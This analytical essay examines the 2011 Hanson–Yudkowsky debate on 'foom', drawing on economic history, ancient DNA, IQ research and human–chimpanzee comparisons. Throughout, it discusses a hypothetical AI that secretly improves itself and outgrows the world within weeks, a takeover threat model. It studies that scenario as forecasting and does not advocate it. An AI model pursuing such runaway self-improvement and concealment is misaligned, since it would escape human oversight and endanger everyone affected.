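# Hanson's "Debating Yudkowsky" (2011): does AI progress come from accumulated content or from better architecture?

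## The 2011 debate and the argument of Hanson's post

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is a long-running disagreement about how powerful artificial intelligence will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks that one project could build an AI able to improve itself, and that this AI could outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or less. Both men call this "foom", or a local intelligence explosion, because it happens in one place. Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks foom is very unlikely. He expects machines to take over most of the world's thinking eventually, but through many small improvements that spread among many groups. The disagreement rests on a broader question about whether the power of minds comes mainly from a few general methods of learning and thinking, or from the many particular things they know and can do.

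Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and worked as an AI researcher for nine years before that. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They once shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued about foom in dozens of posts in 2008, mostly in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints that exchange and includes a transcript of their later debate in person. Early on, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

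In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician Olle Häggström attributes much of the disagreement to how the two men reason. Hanson extends patterns he finds in the past, while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms to things nobody has yet seen. Häggström leans somewhat towards Yudkowsky but declines to say who is right.

### The Jane Street event

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital on Wednesday 29 June 2011. (LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as "Wednesday June 30", but 30 June was a Thursday.) The motion was that the first movers in a future intelligence explosion, meaning the groups that have the new ability before all others, would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Yudkowsky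 argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

The motion was a weaker claim than foom. First movers could do far better than the first industrialists did and still fall well short of taking over the world in a few weeks, so someone could vote for the motion without accepting Yudkowsky's full scenario.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against. Hanson reported the result four days later, on 3 July, in his Overcoming Bias post *Debating Yudkowsky*. He put his "win" in quotation marks because contrarians usually win such debates. For an earlier post on the blog, *Why Refuse To Debate*, he had gone through 27 debates staged by one organisation and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained. He guessed that when an audience hears a position get half the time in a high-profile argument, the position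 comes to seem more nearly as plausible as its rival. At Jane Street, his share of the votes cast rose from 47% to 51%, which is about what a general drift towards an even split would produce regardless of what the debaters said.

The 20 missing votes are a bigger difficulty. The moderator, who called the tally "highly unscientific", told the room that many more people were now undecided. The totals would be exactly the same if 13 supporters and 7 opponents of the motion had become unsure and nobody had changed sides. The margin moved by six votes, which a commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a thread on the forum Less Wrong, pointed out was less than the number of voters who dropped out. The figures are decent evidence that the debate made people less certain, but almost no evidence about which of the two debaters was right.

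### The scenario Hanson attacks

Yudkowsky told the audience that he tends to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team finds some deep insights, adds them to what others have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. In his post, Hanson turns this scenario into a chain of premises, roughly as follows.

1. Many powerful insights into the design of thinking in general remain undiscovered. A brain has to be restructured to use them, so ordinary humans cannot.
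2. AI research reaches a pivotal level of development.
3. One team then discovers such an insight and builds an AI that embodies it.
4. That AI searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams together, even if those teams share their results.
5. It finds another, restructures itself, and repeats the process until it is extraordinarily good at thinking in general.
6. It uses that ability to learn the vast body of specific knowledge that acting in the world requires. Having started out knowing almost nothing, it knows more after a few weeks than the rest of the world put together.

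The hard part is outpacing everyone else combined. An AI that beat its nearest rival by a wide margin would still fall behind if the other teams' pooled discoveries came faster than its own. In 2008 Hanson had guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to get from insignificance to world dominance, measuring capability by total output, something like economic product. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

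Yudkowsky did not accept the sum. He imagined that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude on the way to advanced nanotechnology and then grow further. He also did not think a long series of insights was necessary. At Jane Street he guessed that understanding intelligence would take perhaps ten more major insights, but that one or two might be enough to put a machine decisively ahead. Hanson allows for this in a parenthesis in his post, where he says that a single super-powerful insight might take the AI all the way in one step.

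The time limit matters less than the post's wording suggests. Yudkowsky had written in December 2008 that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. So even a successful argument against a foom lasting a few weeks does not rule out a slower one, which depends on secrecy as well as insight.

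Hanson sets aside advantages that all competing AI teams share. Chips are far faster than neurons, and a program can rewrite its own code in a way no brain can. But every team has chips and code, so neither can explain why one team pulls away from the rest. Yudkowsky had appealed to speed in the debate, picking up a laptop and saying that a machine doing what a brain does, only a million times faster, would get through a subjective year in about thirty-one seconds. Hanson answered that lots of people have those machines in their basements.

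The exclusion works if several teams reach a working AI at about the same time. If one team gets there clearly earlier, the common hardware is no longer common in any useful sense, because only that team has a mind to run on it. A reader named Patri made this objection in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Hanson replied there that anyone who assumes a single team has the smarter-than-human AI has already assumed the asymmetry in dispute. That reply is fair, but it leaves open how much advantage a modest lead would give when fast hardware is already available. Yudkowsky's closing statement at Jane Street rested largely on this point. He expected the first prototype that really worked to be what mattered, because it would run on a fast processor and experiment on its own mental processes.

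Hanson accepted a version of the worry for whole-brain emulation, which means building a computer model from a scan of a particular brain. He thought this was the more likely route to machine intelligence. An emulation does nothing useful until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing power were cheap when the first one worked, its makers could run a great many copies at high speed before anyone else had any. He thought computing was relatively unlikely to be cheap by then.

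### Architecture and content

The argument depends on the distinction between content and architecture. In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson defines a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important, least modular ones. In the debate, a mind's architecture is its general design, meaning the few high-level structures and methods by which it learns and thinks about any topic. Its content is the many particular things it holds, such as facts, skills, routines and strategies.

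Hanson used New York as an illustration. Even if its roads and subways are in the wrong places and its buildings are the wrong height, he predicted that few people would move to a much better planned city built in the desert and open to anyone, because what makes a city good is mostly that lots of people are there doing lots of specific things. He had first used the comparison in a 2010 post, where he added that nobody understands at a deep level why New York works so well and that a city with so many interdependent parts is safer to improve gradually than to redesign.

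Hanson asked where one would look to find the "betterness" of New York, and said it lay in thousands of little things. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car than a city. He described it as a machine that has a function and produces results, and thought one could point to its machinery much as one can point to an engine.

Neither comparison settles much. People go to New York because other people are there, and a planner cannot copy eight million residents into the desert. Knowledge can be copied, at least when someone has written it down, and Yudkowsky's AI would take most of what it needed from the internet. The city comparison therefore supports Hanson only to the extent that content is hard to move from human heads into a machine. Hanson believed it was, and that a lone box would start so far behind that it would have to inherit what people already have. As for the car,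 knowing that it has one function does not tell us how many inventions it took to make it work well. Yudkowsky came closest to the real disagreement when he said that Hanson has to show not only that minds need content, but also that there is no master trick for acquiring it.

The words "content" and "architecture" are also a problem. In the Jane Street debate, Hanson granted that a head could hold much more and be vastly more powerful as a result, but he would call most of the addition content. He said Yudkowsky might prefer to call it architecture, but that architecture consisting of "a million little pieces" is "kind of" content. In the comments under his post, he applied the same rule to a single large improvement. A reader had suggested that a mere implementation trick might take a system from complete inability to full ability, and Hanson replied that such a trick would count as a huge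 architectural innovation.

Taken together, these remarks distinguish content from architecture by the size of the gain, with small gains counted as content and large ones as architecture. On this usage, the claim that a mind built up from small gains owes its power to content is true by definition, and no observation could count against it.

Hanson's thesis holds up if we distinguish how general an improvement is from how large it is. An improvement may be general, helping with every topic, or particular. It may also be chunky, meaning that one discovery yields a very large gain, or it may be one of many small ones. The thesis then contains two claims, either of which could be false. The first is that minds get most of their power from particular knowledge, and the second is that chunky insights into general design are rare. A long run of small improvements to general learning methods would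 count against the first claim but still make foom less likely, because small improvements take time to accumulate and tend to leak to other teams along the way.

### What the two men agree on

Yudkowsky complained during the debate that Hanson kept switching between two positions. One is that no mind could be vastly better than ours, or that nobody could create one. The other is that people will create one, but with many groups succeeding at more or less the same time. Yudkowsky wanted to treat whether the potential exists and whether it is centralised as separate questions.

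Hanson hardly doubted that it exists. When an audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world, he was sure it could. Yudkowsky then held up a phone and asked about something that small, and Hanson said "probably". He disputed the idea that one team would reach it alone. The complaint still has some force, because Hanson used a single argument, the need for vast content, to answer both questions. His reason was that if building a great mind means accumulating many small things, the work is slow and rivals have time to copy it. When another questioner raised the link between speed and concentration, both men accepted that, other speeds being equal, a faster passage from well below human ability to well above it makes a local outcome more likely.

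Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed on much else. In 2008 Hanson wrote that they both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, thought it more likely than not to appear within a century, and wanted some people to work on making it friendly. At Jane Street he added that the world economy might come to grow much faster, and that a box with the mental capacity of the rest of civilisation would be something to fear. He opened by granting that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right. He was glad that Yudkowsky and others were working on that possibility, but worried that such a dramatic scenario draws attention from more likely ones. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson on what would happen if superintelligence arrived, but was surprised that Hanson found it so plausible. Yudkowsky noted that a gradual, widely shared transition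 could still go badly for people whose biological brains nobody can upgrade.

### The reasons on each side

In his post, Hanson attributes to Yudkowsky six reasons for thinking that very powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and gives five of his own for thinking such insights are rare. The table groups the reasons by the kind of evidence they use and keeps the post's numbering.

| Kind of evidence | Yudkowsky's reasons, as Hanson lists them | Hanson's reasons |
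|---|---|---|
| Economic history and innovation | (5) The invention of science allowed progress in diverse fields. | (1) Most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. (2) The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate, apparently through better ways to spread innovations. |
| Human and animal minds | (1) Human mental abilities share a strong common IQ factor. (2) Humans show many specific failings in reasoning. (3) Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. (4) Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. | None |
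| AI systems | (6) Researchers on artificial general intelligence focus on architecture and share little content. | (3) Older AI researchers see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. (4) Douglas Lenat concluded from his program Eurisko that the main obstacle is content. (5) Most AI successes come from cheaper hardware, and most recent big ones from combining many small contributions. |

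The left-hand list is Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's reasons, and it omits the advantages of a first working prototype, which Hanson had excluded from the count. Four of the six reasons in it concern human and animal minds. Hanson answers all four, but none of his own five reasons concerns such minds.

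## Evidence from economic history and innovation

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how he could know that human intelligence is made of a thousand pieces. Hanson first answered from economics, saying that innovation usually takes a few good ideas and then a great deal of detail before anything works well. His example was the locomotive, whose speed and energy efficiency rose over the years in many small steps. Yudkowsky accepted the example but disputed its relevance. He expected a superintelligence to improve in small steps too after its first rounds of self-improvement, but thought the very large insights would come at the start.

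### Small innovations and "betterness"

Hanson explains in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum) why he expects small gains. A tractor can have thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement to one does little for the whole tractor, and improving the same part again does even less. The world economy has more interacting parts than any machine, so it should improve more smoothly. World output did grow fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and no single technology affected the figures much. Hanson adds that most small gains come from people who build and use a thing rather than from research labs, so the things with the most users tend to improve fastest. This would put a machine alone in a basement at a disadvantage.

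The post appeals to "the literature" on innovation without naming a study, but Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* cites some. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a passage from the book with fifteen arguments against foom. In that passage, Hanson cites two works for the claim that research is not vastly underfunded and one for the claim that progress in algorithms follows progress in hardware. He cites nothing specifically for the two claims closest to the post's, that most economic progress does not come from basic research and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the sources Hanson cites present a much weaker picture than his assertions do, and Muehlhauser agreed.

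Even if the literature supports Hanson's claim that small innovations account for most of the total value, a rare innovation could still be enormous, and foom requires only one. Hanson therefore needs a further claim, and he makes it in the same post. He argues that innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and that intelligence has about the widest scope there is, since it covers basically all mental tasks.

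Hanson pressed this point in a June 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". He argued that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much like a comprehensive theory of "betterness". Such a theory might exist, but he doubted it would add much power. The comparison is funny, but I think it is unfair to Yudkowsky.

A better cup of tea and a better planet have no mechanism in common, but proving a theorem and planning a journey may well use the same machinery for learning and search. Whether they do is a question about minds, and using the word "betterness" assumes an answer to it. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that one team often gets far ahead of another. Hanson replied that this happens on relatively narrow things, and Yudkowsky answered that he was imagining a lead in one relatively narrow technology, intelligence.

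The wide scope of machine intelligence also counts against Hanson's argument, because it makes better machine intelligence an exception to the rule about tractor parts. In IEEE Spectrum he argues that even radical nanotechnology would not make growth much faster, because it would only cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which was then under 10% of US output. He thinks a jump in growth has to come from something that affects nearly everything. His candidate is machinery that replaces human labour, since wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

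In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), Hanson still thinks ordinary innovation is smooth, but he finds that improvements in the process of innovation itself came almost entirely in four huge lumps: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. An AI that improves its own ability to invent would seem to belong with these lumps. Hanson answers that all four apparently improved how innovations spread, rather than how anyone created them. A commenter objected that spreading and creating innovations are hard to separate, because natural selection and cultural imitation both produce new variations as they copy.

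### The three growth transitions

Hanson's historical argument rests on growth transitions, meaning lasting jumps in the growth rate of the world economy or population. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted a sequence of exponential curves, one for each way of life, to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. The table shows the results of his preferred fit, from the 2000 revision, alongside what he said at Jane Street about the first movers.

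| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant | What the first movers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | Humans displaced their rivals |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | About half: farmers spread, while other locals copied them and interbred with them |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Edinburgh gained some advantage; northern Europe gained more, but its parts needed one another |

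The last row looks odd because the model treats industrialisation as a long transition that was only half complete. Output was actually doubling about every 15 years.

Hanson used the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*) to combine the output *x* of an old mode with the output *y* of a new one. When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting values of *a* were 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson interprets this as meaning that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and the older economy helped each other. This fits his account of first movers, although the formula describes sectors of an economy, not the groups who ran them.

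Hanson draws two inferences from these transitions. The first, in the 2011 post, is about their cause. Whatever first appeared in humans did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made that ability grow faster, and Hanson says the same of farming and industry. He concludes that each change was mainly a better way to spread innovations, and that any gain in brain design must have worked mainly by helping people spread them. By 2022 he was less sure of the causes. He called his account of farming plausible, "though hardly surely" right, and his account of industry the least certain of all.

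The other inference, that the gains grew more equal each time, comes from Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), which offers three explanations. People got better at sharing information, so a new method could spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. Economies also became interdependent over larger areas. Britain did not gain much relative to the rest of western Europe, because their economies were already linked, but western Europe gained substantially relative to outsiders. Finally, fewer generations now pass each time the economy doubles, so a family or tribe with a head start has less time to multiply. At 25 years to a generation, one doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry.

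Machines could reverse the trend in generations per doubling. If the economy doubled every two weeks, software that can copy itself in an hour would go through 336 generations per doubling. Hanson grants that this explanation is sensitive to changes in generation times, and he relies on the other two. But a reader of the post pointed out that sharing may not carry over to AI either, because rivals could easily work out how a farm or a factory operated, while an AI's code is extremely difficult to copy if its developer keeps it on a private server.

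### Ancient DNA and the spread of farming

The "fifty–fifty" figure for farming can be checked, at least in Europe, because the farmers who came from Anatolia were genetically distinct from the foragers they met. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers spreading across the continent and varied how often foragers learned to farm and how often the two groups had children together. They then looked for settings that matched both the speed of the spread, about one kilometre a year, and the ancestry of 618 people from Neolithic Europe.

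The DNA evidence did not fit the idea that foragers often learned farming from farmers. Earlier studies had put early-farmer ancestry above 75% across Neolithic Europe, but in the simplest version of the model that share fell below half once the learning rate reached about 0.1 per generation. The model fit best with almost no mating between the groups and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converting a forager in any year.

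Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, gives Hanson more support. Fort used the dates of about 900 archaeological sites to map how fast farming advanced, and concluded that it spread by copying in northern Europe, the Alps and west of the Black Sea, but that migration contributed in the Balkans and central Europe. However, LaPolice and colleagues found that realistic amounts of copying hardly change the speed of the advance, so speed is weak evidence of how much copying took place. Ancestry is better evidence, and it shows that the incoming farmers' share of ancestry in Europe was well above half.

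This weakens Hanson's trend but does not overturn it. If the spread of farming was closer to a replacement than to an even split, most of the move towards equality happened in a single step, between farming and industry. But the transition to farming does not look much like a small project in a basement overtaking everyone else. Europe's first farmers were a large population that took some 3,500 years to reach the north. Agriculture also arose independently in several genetically distinct groups in the Fertile Crescent, and Anatolia's own foragers became farmers.

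### How much three cases can support

Three cases make a small sample, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one, and forecast an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler model, which adds up four exponentials and fits the same data almost as well, gives a doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. He tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the one he preferred predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

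The early data are also partly constructed. The economic historian Brad De Long inferred ancient output from estimates of ancient population, and Hanson took the oldest of his population figures from genetic studies. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built an elaborate statistical model of long-run growth conceded that, with data this poor, fancy mathematics is not obviously better than verbal debate. Some researchers see one continuous acceleration in the same record. If they are right, there are no separate transitions to count. Hanson tested the simplest curve of that kind, which had an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for his own model, and implied infinite output in 2004.

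The three transitions provide little evidence about the chance of a takeover by one small group, as a rough calculation shows. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If no small group took over in any of the three transitions, the rule gives a one in five chance for the next. Hanson's 2008 estimate for a sudden takeover by a single hand-coded AI was under 1%, so most of his confidence must come from something other than this count.

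### Yudkowsky's objections to the comparison

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was looking at the wrong transitions. He expected the next big change to look more like the rise of human intelligence than like the Industrial Revolution. He compared the AI projects of 2011 to species, which share genes only among their own members, because each project tended to write its own code and used little of the knowledge that other projects had built up. Hanson agreed that humans had outcompeted every other species, but said this was because humans had no real way to share what they had with other species. Both men therefore treated sharing as decisive, but they disagreed about whether AI teams would share much.

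Yudkowsky also argued that history contains master tricks. In his account, chemists and biologists adopted the same core insight, the experimental method, rather than inventing separate methods of inquiry. They then developed specialised skills very quickly by earlier standards. He thought farming was the most likely counterexample, but even there the idea of growing plants came before the skills for growing particular ones. Hanson replies in the post that science needed enough people, communication and activity to get going. He suspects that people had tried similar things many times before on too small a scale.

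Both accounts of science could be true, since a method may be powerful and still need many people to apply it. For the question of foom, it matters more that farming and science both spread beyond their inventors. Neighbours could see what farmers were growing, and scientists publish their work. These cases support the idea that a general method can generate content quickly, but they offer no example of one small group keeping such a method to itself.

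Yudkowsky objected more broadly to arguing from comparisons at all. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he describes a commenter who dismissed the intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said had never come true. Hanson grouped the same event with farming and industry and got a very different prediction. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to predict a new one. He preferred to suppose that somebody takes a particular step and then work out what would happen.

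In a comment on the forum thread *outside view as conversationhalter*, Hanson objected that he had done far more than project a fourth jump from the last three. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) treats the three transitions only as a "useful if weak data-driven prior", a starting estimate to adjust as better evidence arrives, and does not claim that a hidden law makes such events alike. He argues that dozens of factors affecting growth came and went over a few million years, but overall growth jumped only three times. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor, and most new factors do not cause a jump. To judge whether this one is special, he prefers concepts that economists have tested on real cases to concepts invented for the purpose.

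Hanson's starting point is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether self-redesign resembles the dozens of factors that changed little or the handful that had very large effects. He concedes that the answer depends on which categories one uses, and his own 2022 list puts changes in the process of innovation in the second group.

### From small innovations to no runaway team

Even if every gain is small, one team might collect gains faster than the rest. Patri, the reader who had challenged Hanson over the advantages of a first working AI, gave an example in the comments on Overcoming Bias. Suppose the world's computing power grows by 59% a year, doubling every 18 months, while the leading team's grows by 69% because its AI helps with the research. The team's computing power relative to the world's then grows by about 6.3% a year (1.69/1.59) and doubles in roughly 11 years. A team that started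 with a thousandth of the world's computing power would need about 113 years to match the rest of the world.

Patri said that this gives no explosion in weeks. He was more interested in what happens if the advantage feeds back into the growth rate. If the leader's extra growth is proportional to its current advantage, for example, the advantage might first double in about eight years, then in about four, then in about two, and the formula reaches infinity after about sixteen years. Real growth would hit limits well before then, but the example shows that small steps do not rule out a runaway lead. The lead would probably build for years first, though, which would give rivals time to notice and respond.

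A large gap in ability may also be slow to turn into control. Yudkowsky recalled an argument by Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to their 2008 debate, that whoever could run brain emulations 10% faster would soon own the whole market. He contrasted this with a study, which he thought was McKinsey's, in which factories differed fivefold in productivity and the less productive ones still took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that control can come slowly "in real life", but only because markets are inefficient.

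Hanson's favourite example of a failed takeoff was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Yudkowsky argued that the team failed to take off because too little of what it produced improved its ability to produce more.

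### Leaks and secrecy

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the conditions that let one competitor pull ahead of the others. In a 2008 post that they reprint, Hanson lists more than a dozen, including designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and notes that information leaks hold a leader back. Yudkowsky accepted every condition on the list. At Jane Street, they argued about how much information AI teams would leak.

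Hanson's model was Silicon Valley, where a software company accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them because it gains other companies' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this is only a weaker form of publication. He knew of no group of firms, such as three leading trading houses, that shared discoveries among themselves and withheld them from everyone else. He argued that research was either public or proprietary, and that a secretive team could use whatever was public and give nothing back. He joked that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

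When Hanson asked why firms do not keep more secrets if they can, Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency does so successfully. The example shows that an organisation can sustain secrecy, but it is weaker evidence on whether a secretive team can innovate faster than everyone who shares. Hanson thought a team would lose more from isolation than it gained.

An audience member then suggested that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of usefully linked knowledge. Hanson replied that the number of insights matters more than how fast they leak. If one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, and they have thirty that it lacks, its advantage may be small even before anything leaks. But if only one insight matters, a single team may well have it alone for a while. This is Hanson's strongest argument linking small innovations to a shared transition, and it does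 not require teams to share their insights willingly.

The audience member's point is still something of a problem for Hanson. If Hanson is right that a mind's power lies mostly in its content, a rival who hires away an engineer gets only a small part of that content. The rival would have to steal the whole system or spend years building one.

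## Evidence from human and animal minds

Economic history shows what people achieved with brains of much the same design. Yudkowsky was more interested in what happens when the design changes, so he compared people with one another and with apes.

### The IQ factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for most of this overlap, and call it the general factor, or *g*. Yudkowsky took *g* as a sign that mental tasks share common machinery. He suggested to the Jane Street audience that their firm would slip in the rankings if it taught the same jobs to people with IQs thirty points lower. But he said a thirty-point difference is tiny compared with giving someone new brain areas.

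Hanson replied that workers are useful largely because they have learned particular jobs. He also offered other explanations for the correlation between abilities at different tasks. People who are clever in one way may have children with people who are clever in another, and their children may inherit both talents. Skill at one task may help with the next. Brains may also differ in some chemical resource that every task uses. He adds in his Overcoming Bias post that there is little reason to think people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack.

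Yudkowsky's account of evolution supports Hanson on this last point. Suppose a piece of brain machinery needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have the full set, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Complex machinery has to build up one gene at a time, each spreading widely before the next becomes useful, and Yudkowsky concluded that all healthy people have the same parts. In that case IQ differences reflect how well the shared parts work, and comparing people cannot show what a new part would add. A general factor also doesn't show how many parts a mind has, because a thousand separate skills would still produce one if they all depended on the same blood supply. In his closing statement Yudkowsky called the factor "pretty weak evidence", which seems right.

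### Errors in reasoning

His next example was the Wason selection task. Four cards have a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the visible faces are 4, 7, A and K. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. The answer is the 4 and the K, because a consonant behind the 4 or an even number behind the K would break the rule. Many people choose the 4 and the A, although nothing behind the A could break the rule.

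Yudkowsky thought it damning that a brain with billions of neurons fails at this. Hanson answered that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it is unclear how much people's biases hurt them in ordinary decisions. He expected cheaper computing to make future minds more reliable, but did not consider that a new architectural insight.

The errors show that better minds are possible, which Hanson never denied. The case for foom depends on whether one discovery would remove most of them. Yudkowsky said the research literature describes a hundred different ways human thinking goes wrong. Each might need a separate fix. People also do much better on the Wason task when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. The logic and the brain are the same in both versions, so the improvement comes from content.

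### Chimpanzees, culture and science

Yudkowsky's best evidence is the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, and brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. He argued that evolution had no time to build much new machinery. At Jane Street he cited a calculation that natural selection can add about one bit of information to a species' genes per generation, though he said another argument allowed a faster rate. With twenty-year generations, one bit per generation adds up to 250,000 bits over five million years, or about 31 kilobytes. If that is even roughly right, humans and chimpanzees differ very little in design despite the large gap in ability.

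Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Chimpanzees pass on some skills, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. Language made human culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wide ranges gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans who had crossed that threshold nor trade with them, which also explains why there aren't twenty species, each good at a different kind of thinking, as Yudkowsky had asked.

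Later research supports much of this. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from many connected people who copy, recombine and slightly improve what others do. They cite explorers who, despite their large brains, could not survive in unfamiliar environments without local know-how. In their simulation, culture starts to build on itself only under narrow conditions, including accurate copying, large and well-connected groups, and ancestors who were already good at learning alone.

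Those conditions still involve brain design. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that accurate copying depends partly on mental abilities, such as understanding what another person is thinking. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantity and cause, but far better at social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone. Hanson could say that humans began with an advantage in acquiring culture rather than in thinking generally. Yudkowsky could reply that a better way to learn from others is a general method of learning, and so counts as architecture.

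Experiments in the 2020s showed that humans are not the only animals that can learn from others what they could not invent alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that chimpanzees learned to work a puzzle box from trained companions, after months in which none of them had solved it on their own. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues found that some bumblebees learned a two-step task from trained bees, although bees without a trained partner never worked it out. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman have since argued that human culture is special because it can keep developing without an obvious limit. These results fit Hanson's idea of a threshold, since other species seem to have the beginnings of cumulative culture but then stall. However, the results don't show what allowed humans to go further.

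Yudkowsky asked why we cannot raise chimpanzees to be scientists. He cited Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who picked up human symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi learned a surprising amount but never did science. Hanson answered that people have domesticated very few animals, and that most animals refuse orders they are clever enough to understand. A chimpanzee might work well for hours and smash everything the following week. Yudkowsky then asked whether a domesticated chimpanzee would make a good scientist, and Hanson said only that laboratories have many jobs that need little intelligence.

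That reply explains why chimpanzees don't sweep laboratory floors, but not why Kanzi, who cooperated with people and had access to human content from growing up among them, could not learn what a human child learns. Hanson's comparison with people of low IQ, who also cannot work at the top levels of society, does not solve this problem, because nearly all of them learn to speak. The case for some important difference in brain design is therefore strong. Hanson partly allowed for this when he said that "something happened" to humans, and asked how many more such changes remain to be found.

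The invention of science helps less with that question. It is good evidence that general methods matter, but poor evidence that a redesigned brain would find more of them, because science spread among people whose brains stayed the same. Anyone with some training can use the experimental method, whereas ordinary brains cannot use the insights in Hanson's version of the foom scenario. Hanson's point about needing enough people and communication fits Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of innovation.

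### Brain size and returns to better design

The chimpanzee comparison provides little evidence about AI if the change that produced humans was the last of its kind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looks for signs that better brain design was yielding diminishing returns and finds none.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor saving the energy and the brain would shrink. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that better mental methods must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to buy so much more light that their total spending rises.

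Another argument is that sharply falling returns to intelligence should have brought its evolution almost to a halt. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 10,000, a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations, while a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and needs about 18,000. Yet instead of showing such a slowdown, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million years, less than the 3.2 million Yudkowsky allows for the step before it. He admits that these are convenient landmarks and not equal units of progress.

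Yudkowsky concedes that brain size is very weak evidence of how large the returns were. Muthukrishna and Henrich's model also offers a rival explanation, in which larger brains evolve because they store useful knowledge. That knowledge supports larger groups, which hold more knowledge worth learning, and so extra brain tissue becomes more valuable. The fossil record would look much the same whether the rising returns came from better general methods or from a growing stock of content, so it cannot show whether Yudkowsky or Hanson is right.

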